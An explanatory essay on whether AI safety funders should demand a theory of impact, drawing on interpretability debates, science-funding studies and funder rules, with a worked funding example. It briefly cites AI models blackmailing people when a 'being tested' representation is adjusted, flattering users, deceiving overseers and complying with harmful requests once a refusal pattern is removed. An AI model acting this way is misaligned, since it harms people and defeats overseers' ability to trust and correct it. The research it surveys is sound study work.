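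Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to find out what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a trained model with its earlier version and found that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to correct itself. If they supplied the "Wait", the earlier version was fairly good at continuing. They suspected that it already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, they had the earlier version write the text and used the trained model only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the improvement from training.

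The team's experience also suggests that exploratory research benefits from having some goal. When its members read through transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, they found some strange things, including a model that wrote "My trust in reality is fading". But they say the work was much less productive until they had a tentative goal. One reader of the post proposed exempting researchers who can't find a suitable task, if they explain why their problem makes one hard to find and why they should continue anyway. The reply was that this seemed reasonable but set a high bar.

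Vaintrob, in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, comes closer to Ngo's position. Vaintrob compares the field to a map with blank patches, and suggests filling some in before plotting a course across it. Vaintrob sees little point in a full plan for how one study would lead to a saved world, because nobody knows what researchers will come to understand about AI or how companies and governments will respond. Vaintrob would still avoid work that is too speculative or depends on too much backchaining.

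### Ambition with measurable progress

Four days after Nanda's team published its post, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal the team had given up, which was to understand neural networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two reasons for pursuing it. The first is that a model's behaviour can be a poor guide to what is happening inside it. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by making it print messages, each of which reveals a little, whereas a proper debugging tool shows the programmer at once which assumptions were wrong.

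The second reason is that future AI will probably differ a lot from today's. If developers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. Gao thinks many of the pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that people are just hoping they last long enough.

Gao agrees that open-ended exploration produces a disproportionate share of breakthroughs, but thinks a field also needs good feedback. Researchers can test whether they understand a circuit by disabling everything outside it and seeing if the model still does the task. By this kind of measure, the field has made progress. In 2022, researchers described the circuit that leads GPT-2 to choose "Mary" as the next word. It has more than two dozen parts with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half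 a dozen channels and neurons. However, they did this in new models trained to be easy to interpret, and would still have to extend the method to existing ones.

Ambitious work can come with tests that it might fail. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao knows of. Gao can't offer a near-term use for this research, but it would still meet a requirement that accepted measurable progress instead. That would not satisfy Nanda's team. After its experience with sparse autoencoders, the team wants researchers to judge even ambitious methods by what they make possible.

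A critic in the comments doubted that the goal is attainable, arguing that AI models absorb too much of the world's detail for any person to hold in mind. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. The critic asked how the goal would differ from the pragmatic one if Gao settled for less certainty. Yet the critic wanted most of this research to continue, because it seemed especially likely to produce new affordances and to remain useful for very different AI. People can therefore disagree about whether a research goal is attainable and still agree to fund the first few years of work towards it.

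yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), fears that a middle position will not last. Interpretability research can earn credit for explaining a model or for improving a safety score. In principle a team can do both, but a score is much easier to see. Researchers who study a model's internals also have more work to do than rivals who only adjust its instructions, and a funder who compares their scores will drop them before they have understood anything. yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic acknowledges that users can't trace an explanation to a particular part of that activity, and that the text could describe something that isn't there. yogesh concludes that the method may fail both as science and as a safety tool.

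Nanda's team has a partial answer. It asks researchers who offer a new method to compare it with simpler rivals, but an explanation needs only to make a surprising prediction that comes true. For example, some of the team proposed that a single pattern of internal activity controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. This predicts that removing the pattern will make the model comply, and it does. That test measures understanding directly. But the explanation still has to matter for safety, and a busy funder may not distinguish between the two standards. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* is another attempt at a position between Nanda's and Gao's, based on the view that each has seen something important that the other has missed.

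### How Lindsey's team works

Lindsey's team at Anthropic is a good test of this, because it has produced useful safety work without first having a use in mind. Its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with curiosity about what steering would do. Nanda's team, which asked Lindsey about his methods, describes the usual approach as taking an interesting question and trying things until the answer becomes clear. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too early.

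A project led by Christina Lu, whom Lindsey supervised, is a purer case of exploratory research. It began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the helpful character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a definite goal. They eventually noticed that the main variation in the model's internal activity seemed to correspond to how much it was being the Assistant. They could then test whether keeping that quantity high would make the model resist jailbreaks better and flatter people less, without making it less capable. Nanda's team thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for such a test from the beginning.

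A requirement to fix a task in advance could have stopped good research, but a looser requirement probably would not have. Before starting, the researchers could have written that chatbots are safe largely because they stay in character, that nobody knows what keeps them in character, and that finding out might help developers notice when a model is slipping out of it. Writing this would have taken an afternoon, and a reviewer could have seen from it why the question was worth a month of work.

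Other researchers can conclude only so much from this example. Nanda's team chose it because it had succeeded, which is also the problem with citing Newton. The team gives two reasons why exploration is more likely to succeed for Lindsey's group. The group is among the first to see inside new models and has training data that outsiders can't get, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. It also has unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. A student working with public models that hundreds of people have already studied has neither advantage.

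The team has recently turned towards work with a quick payoff, but Lindsey still includes basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training. A team can evidently do open-ended research while working to a deadline for useful results, at least when a colleague has a misbehaving model to explain.

### Evidence from science funding

Nobody has tested whether asking for a theory of impact keeps out good exploratory work in AI safety. Economists have studied related questions in medical research, which has far more grants to study.

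Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within a grant competition at a leading American university. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, which produced 2,130 evaluations. They measured novelty by how many of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in earlier research. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own speciality, perhaps because they could see more of the faults.

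This supports part of Ngo's second claim, since reviewers do seem to mark down unfamiliar ideas. But the experiment did not test a requirement to describe impact, so reviewers might still mark down unfamiliar ideas if such a requirement were dropped. Boudreau and colleagues also did not follow the proposals to see whether the novel ones would have turned out better. The result should carry over to AI safety fairly well, even if time is short, because it concerns experts' immediate reactions to proposals. A theory of impact could make those reactions worse by giving reviewers more steps to dispute, or better by showing them why a strange idea matters.

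*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides the best evidence for giving scientists freedom. It compares two ways of funding life science research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports people for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is forgiving at the first review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, usually pays for a specific project over a shorter period and expects results before renewing it. The economists matched 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, and compared how each group's output changed.

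"Incentives and Creativity" estimated that the Howard Hughes programme increased a scientist's publications by 39%, and publications among the most cited 1% by 96%. The funded scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than the least cited of their earlier work. One would expect both results if freedom led scientists to take more risks, and they fit the idea that exploratory research has heavier tails.

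The cause of the difference is harder to establish. Howard Hughes investigators got longer grants, more freedom, generous funding and the institute's prestige all at once. The institute also picks people it expects to do well, and matching can only correct for differences that show up in the records. For AI safety, the larger problem is that these were established scientists whose papers had years to collect citations. A funder can copy the five-year term, but that is a poor choice if the critical decisions about AI come in three years. Giving an experienced researcher freedom for six months would be easier to justify, though the study doesn't show that such a short period has the same effect.

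*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) looked at practical uses instead of citations by other scientists, tracing 365,380 NIH grants from 1980 to 2007 to later patents. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, but about 30% produced papers that a patent later cited. Whether a grant was for basic or applied research made no systematic difference to its chance of producing a paper cited by a patent.

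A funder who rejected the basic projects for lack of an obvious use would therefore have lost about as many useful results per grant as one who rejected the applied projects. This is evidence against the view that basic research is useless, but it does not support the stronger claim, which Ngo's examples might suggest, that basic research is better. The NIH, which exists to improve health, had also approved all these projects, so even the basic ones were probably less open-ended than a project that began with "What is the Assistant?". Patent citations are also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a patent can cite a paper for a trivial reason or cover an invention that does harm.

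Patents can also cite a paper decades after it appears. The study counts a discovery used twenty years later as a success, but in AI safety that might be too late. Slow research can still be worthwhile, however. Suppose an exploratory project needs eight years to produce results, and there is a 60% chance that the field has that long. To have the same expected value as a project that produces results immediately, its results have to be worth about 1.7 times as much, which is a modest requirement if basic science really has heavier tails. If the chance is 10%, they have to be worth ten times as much.

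Short timelines count more against projects that take longer, and exploratory projects vary enormously in length. Gao's goal may take a decade, though one supporter hopes that AI systems will do much of the work, so an argument from short timelines can be strong against it. The same argument can have almost no force against the project by Lu's team, which took a month or two.

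## How to set the requirement in a funding round or research programme

A funder with hundreds of applicants needs a written rule because it can't practically phone every researcher whose proposal raises doubts, as a reviewer could with a single proposal. The wording of the rule affects who applies as well as who gets money.

### What funders ask for now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, comes close to making a theory of impact compulsory. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the fund of the same name gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, which opened in 2025. Proposals had to pass all five criteria, which were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that an actionable proposal should "outline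 pathways for impact", including how the team would disseminate its findings, share them with "key stakeholders" or apply them. An otherwise excellent proposal could therefore be rejected for not including a pathway.

This requirement may be looser in practice than it sounds. A plan to publish the results and send them to the right people seems to be enough, and that covers only the early steps of a causal route. The first-stage form had no separate box for the pathway, so applicants had to fit it into the 500 words for the problem or the 500 for deliverables and a timeline. According to one answer in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), applications "must pass all criteria", but according to another, assessors judge first-stage applications "holistically". A mathematician with a brilliant idea and a vague pathway could not have told from these answers whether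 to apply.

AISI also runs a Challenge Fund with smaller grants. UK AISI's *Grants* asks applicants for "clear pathways to impact" and for research that would not happen without the money. The second condition is useful because it rules out work that somebody else would do anyway.

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, weighs the theory of impact alongside other considerations. "Theory of change" is the first of six listed in its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026. Staff ask whether the project has a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk, and whether that strategy justifies the activities the grant would pay for. The second question helps them identify applicants who attach a good theory to unrelated work. Staff consider the theory from the first short application onward, along with the applicant's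 track record and judgement. They give it no fixed weight, so a strong applicant can presumably make up for a weak theory.

The same funder required much less of most applicants in its technical call a year earlier. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for work in 21 research areas. Staff wrote the theory of impact themselves, as two "motivations": keeping AI agents of roughly human ability under control, and finding safety methods that still work on far more capable systems. Applicants began by submitting 300 words about their project and were told that "we may ask you to connect your proposal to these motivations".

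The exceptions were in areas where the funder was more doubtful. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, the detailed guide to the 21 areas, accepted "moonshots" (entirely new plans for aligning superintelligent AI) only if applicants explained why the plan "would meaningfully reduce risk if it goes well". Researchers who wanted to use toy models (deliberately simplified networks) to explain something puzzling about language models had to give clear reasons why it was important to understand. In other areas, the staff themselves suggested loosely how the research might help. They admitted that one set of questions, about why networks perform better on new data than theory guarantees, was not directly related to the risks, but thought that answering them might produce better theories of how networks learn.

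### The Heilmeier questions

An older set of questions comes from DARPA, the American military's research agency. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, wanted anyone proposing a research programme to answer roughly these:

1. What are you trying to do, without jargon?
2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits of that?
3. What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will succeed?
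4. Who cares, and what difference will success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. How much will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What are the midterm and final "exams" that will show whether it worked?

The fourth question on Heilmeier's list comes closest to a theory of impact, but an applicant can answer it in one sentence without giving any of the links between the research and its impact. The list is stronger on evidence, because the eighth question makes applicants commit to tests in advance and the second makes it hard for them to ignore a simpler method that already works.

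A safety funder would also need to ask what harm a project could do if it works as hoped, since applicants would mostly answer the question about risks with ways the project might fail.

Exploratory researchers would also have trouble with the list, mostly with the last question. When Christina Lu's team set out to learn what a chatbot's Assistant character is, they could have said plainly what they were trying to do and why it mattered, but they could not have described the final exam because they did not yet know what they would find.

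### Five choices

A funder can require a causal route for each project, for each research agenda, or only for its whole portfolio. Requiring one for each project exposes weak projects, but applicants end up writing out the same later steps of the route. If 300 applicants each spend three hours explaining why a company would act on evidence of deception, they spend 900 hours, about half a working year, on an argument the funder could have written in a week.

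A route written for a whole agenda avoids this waste but doesn't help anyone choose between two projects on that agenda. It therefore makes sense for the funder to write the distant links once for each agenda and for applicants to write the near ones: what they expect to learn, who would use it first and what would make them stop. The funder can also check the whole portfolio for projects that would all fail together, which no applicant can see from a single proposal. For example, twelve grants might all depend on the same tool working on larger models.

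The next choice is whether applicants or reviewers write the route. Applicants know their work best, but they want the money and so have more reason to exaggerate. Reviewers can also see the other proposals. Some funders already do part of this writing. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, from the training programme MATS, describes a placement in which new safety researchers write up grant investigations. They also interview outside experts and assess possible projects for importance, tractability and neglectedness (how little work others are doing on the problem).

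But reviewers write good routes only for work they understand. Open Philanthropy admitted that its 21 areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and that it might be unable to tell good moonshots from bad ones. UK AISI compromises by having shortlisted applicants spend three or four weeks improving their proposals with one of its researchers, who then stays off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias". This should help people who do good research but write poor applications, although proposals that pass through the same few advisers may start to sound alike.

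The timing of the requirement matters most for exploratory work. Asking for the route to impact before work starts lets the funder avoid paying anything for a bad project, while asking at a checkpoint lets the team base the route on results. UK AISI planned an earlier programme, *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, this way, expecting to make around 20 exploratory or proof-of-concept grants and then invite larger bids. Coefficient Giving typically gives a new governance grantee one or two years of funding and considers renewal once there is evidence of success.

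A checkpoint is only useful if a team can report bad news safely. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones, and a team that can't complete its project may lose its funding or have to repay part of it unless it has valid reasons. These are ordinary protections for public money, but a researcher who discovers in month three that the idea is wrong might carry on anyway if the agreed milestone was a working tool. A safer milestone would be a decision, such as "by month three, report whether the method beats a simple prompt, and stop if it doesn't".

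The checkpoint also has to suit the length of the work. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers funding for one to three years, and a project that long can drift if nobody reviews it until the end. In a footnote to *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy acknowledges that fundamental research often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques, but it still wanted to fund some because there may be enough time. A funder who accepts that argument can't expect every project to have a user within a year.

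Then the funder has to decide how much the theory of impact counts. A pass/fail requirement is clear and quick to apply, but each one added can reject more sound proposals. If assessors recognise a sound proposal 90% of the time on each of five criteria, and their mistakes are independent, only 59% of sound proposals will pass all five. Criteria can also conflict. The Alignment Project wants work that goes beyond "incremental improvements" and is also actionable. Strict assessors could reject a plan to make an existing monitor 10% cheaper to run because it is incremental, and a new theory of how models form goals because it is hard to act on.

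If reviewers score the theory of impact instead of treating it as a pass/fail requirement, excellent research can make up for a vague theory. But a polished theory can also make up for dull research, and language models have made polished text easy to produce. If reviewers read the theory but don't use it to score or reject applications, applicants have little reason to exaggerate, but also little reason to think it through. The funder should publish how much weight the theory carries, whatever that is. When Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, announced a funding call in global health, one commenter asked how much of the case for "credibility and theory of change" had to fit into the 2,000-character first application, and how much could wait.

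The last choice is whether to exempt part of the budget from the requirement. The exempt part needs its own rules, or it will fill up with proposals that could not meet the main rules.

### Google DeepMind's rules for exploration

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has published rules for its own exploratory projects that an outside funder could adapt. The rules set conditions on where a project starts and when it ends, instead of requiring a complete causal account of how it would lead to impact.

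The researchers begin in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks valuable from several angles. Google DeepMind's companion post says they need "at least one somewhat plausible story" for how the work would help, but not a single theory of impact they are confident in. They also prefer settings that few people have studied, because there is more left to find.

They then set a time limit, aiming to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. Every few days the researchers ask what the main idea is and whether they have been sidetracked. When the time is up, they review their progress, ideally with someone from outside the project.

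Once researchers think they have found something, they look for a task that would validate it. They can choose the task to fit the insight, but it must not depend only on interpretability's own concepts. Suppose they believe they have found the part of a model that represents being tested. An experiment in which adjusting this part makes the model blackmail people more often is stronger evidence than a chart showing that the part responds to tests.

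If they can't find such a task, they either stop or extend the time once, with a new limit. Nanda's team suggests that researchers who go through several rounds without validating anything should consider switching to focused projects for a while, partly to build the skills that make exploration productive. For people early in their careers, the team often recommends a milder version from the start, in which they pick a tentative task, work on it for a few days, then reconsider it.

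The team sets a higher standard for work on tiny language models, and that standard also applies to work on other toy models and on models deliberately trained to have a fault. Projects that use any of these models need a more convincing North Star and proxy task than other projects do.

The rules are looser for slow work. The right limit depends on how long the experiments take, how expensive they are and how many people are involved, though the team gives no figures. A funder could set the limit in experiments instead of weeks. If two weeks is enough for ten quick experiments, a group whose experiments take a week each would get ten weeks.

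Nanda's team also thinks Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic has good reason to relax these rules. Lu's project, which Lindsey supervised, took a month or two to find its direction. Under a two-week limit with one two-week extension, the researchers would have had four weeks and might have stopped before they noticed anything.

A short limit will lose some projects like that one, but it lets a researcher try 26 ideas a year at two weeks each, compared with six or seven at two months each. The short limit produces more successes unless the longer explorations succeed more than four times as often. That might happen in a subject where nothing interesting shows up in the first month.

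An outside funder can't review a project every fortnight. It could pay for six months, let the team set its own limits, and ask for a short record of each direction the team tried and why they continued or dropped it.

### Twenty proposals under two rules

Suppose a funder has $800,000 and 20 teams each ask for $100,000. Reviewers score the quality of each team's research out of 10 and decide separately whether its proposal has a complete causal route. They find that 13 of the proposals do.

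Under a strict gate, the funder considers only those thirteen and funds the best eight. Under the other rule, it spends $600,000 that way and reserves $200,000 for exploratory proposals. To qualify for the reserved money, a team needs a realistic setting, a loose purpose, a time limit of six months or less and a promise to test whatever it finds.

| Proposal | Score | Strict gate | Gate with exploratory share |
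|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6: complete routes | 9.3 to 7.7 | Funded | Funded |
| 7: a cheaper lie detector for release tests | 7.5 | Funded | **Refused** |
| 8: a set of models with planted faults | 7.4 | Funded | **Refused** |
| 9 to 13: complete routes | 7.3 to 5.8 | Refused | Refused |
| 14: why AI agents abandon some tasks halfway | 8.8 | Refused | **Funded** |
| 15: what changes inside a model when it plays a character | 8.2 | Refused | **Funded** |
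| 16 and 17: other exploratory work on current models | 7.6 and 7.0 | Refused | Refused |
| 18: how a tiny model does addition | 8.5 | Refused | Refused |
| 19: a three-year theory of how training produces goals | 8.0 | Refused | Refused |
| 20: a monitoring tool that "will improve oversight" | 7.9 | Refused | Refused |

The funder gives up proposals 7 and 8, the two weakest it would otherwise have funded, and gains the two strongest exploratory ones. Reviewers could hardly tell 7 and 8 from number 9. The trade seems good, though the scores measure only the quality of the research, and 7 and 8 at least had a route by which good research would reduce the risk.

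A larger share would be harder to justify. If the funder reserved $400,000, it would also drop proposals 5 and 6, which scored 7.9 and 7.7, to fund proposals 16 and 17, which scored 7.6 and 7.0. A funder can look for the right amount to reserve by comparing the last project it would fund from the reserved money with the last it would fund from the rest of the budget.

The strict gate also rewards dishonesty. Suppose team 15 invents a company that wants its results. Its proposal now has a complete route and a score of 8.2, so it takes the place of number 8. Team 14, which had a better proposal but admitted that it didn't know who would use the results, still gets nothing.

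Proposals 18 and 19 lose under both rules. Team 18 could qualify by naming something in a large model that its findings would help to explain. Team 19 has a harder problem, because it won't have anything to test for years. A funder who wants such work needs another arrangement, such as the "planning grants" of three or six months that Open Philanthropy offered moonshot teams, mainly to write up the idea in more depth, consult advisers and find partners. Proposal 20 may just be badly written. With a score of 7.9, it would win a grant under either rule if its route were complete, so the funder should ask the team to say who would use the tool before rejecting the proposal.

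The funder could also stretch the reserved money by paying in stages. Suppose each exploratory project needs $25,000 to explore and $75,000 to follow up, and has a 30% chance of finding something that passes a test. If the funder pays for proposals 14 and 15 in full, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. If it pays for the first stage of all four exploratory projects on current models, the chance rises to 76%, and it can still afford to follow up one success. However, there is a 35% chance that two or more succeed, and the funder could then follow up only one of them. The calculation also assumes that proposals 16 and 17 are as likely to succeed as 14 and 15, which scored higher.

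### How each design goes wrong

Every version of the requirement can fail, and the funder can often see this in its own records.

| Design | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Strict gate for every project | Applicants invent users and uses | Statements become nearly identical, and the people they name have never heard of the project |
| Gate with a short deadline for results | Researchers with long projects stop applying | The share of applications that need more than two years falls from round to round |
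| Theory of impact earns a score | Good writers beat good researchers | Scores for the route rise, but no more projects find a user |
| Funder writes the route for each agenda | Applicants copy the funder's blind spots | Almost nobody applies from outside the listed areas or disputes the funder's reasoning |
| Reviewers only read the statement | Nobody uses it | Reviewers' notes never mention it |
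| Route due at a checkpoint | Nobody wants to end a colleague's job | Every project passes and every extension goes through |
| Exploratory share | Exploration never ends, or weak focused projects move in | Final reports list activities but no test, and proposals that failed the gate come back as "exploratory" |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Statements may resemble each other because the funder gave everyone the same template, and every project may pass a checkpoint because the funder chose well. A funder can check by looking closely at a few cases, for example by phoning three of the named users or asking an outsider to reread the reports from five projects that received extensions.

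To find out whether the requirement discourages long projects, a funder has to count applications as well as grants, and ask a few people who decided not to apply about their reasons. The share of grants going to long projects may stay steady even if half the researchers with such projects have stopped applying.

To learn whether the rule rejects good research, the funder also has to follow the proposals it turned down. It could list those that failed only on the theory of impact and check two years later which ones found money elsewhere and what they produced. The results would be biased, because the projects that found other backers were probably the better ones. A fairer test would be to fund two of the listed proposals, chosen at random, in each round and compare their results over several years with those of the projects that barely passed.
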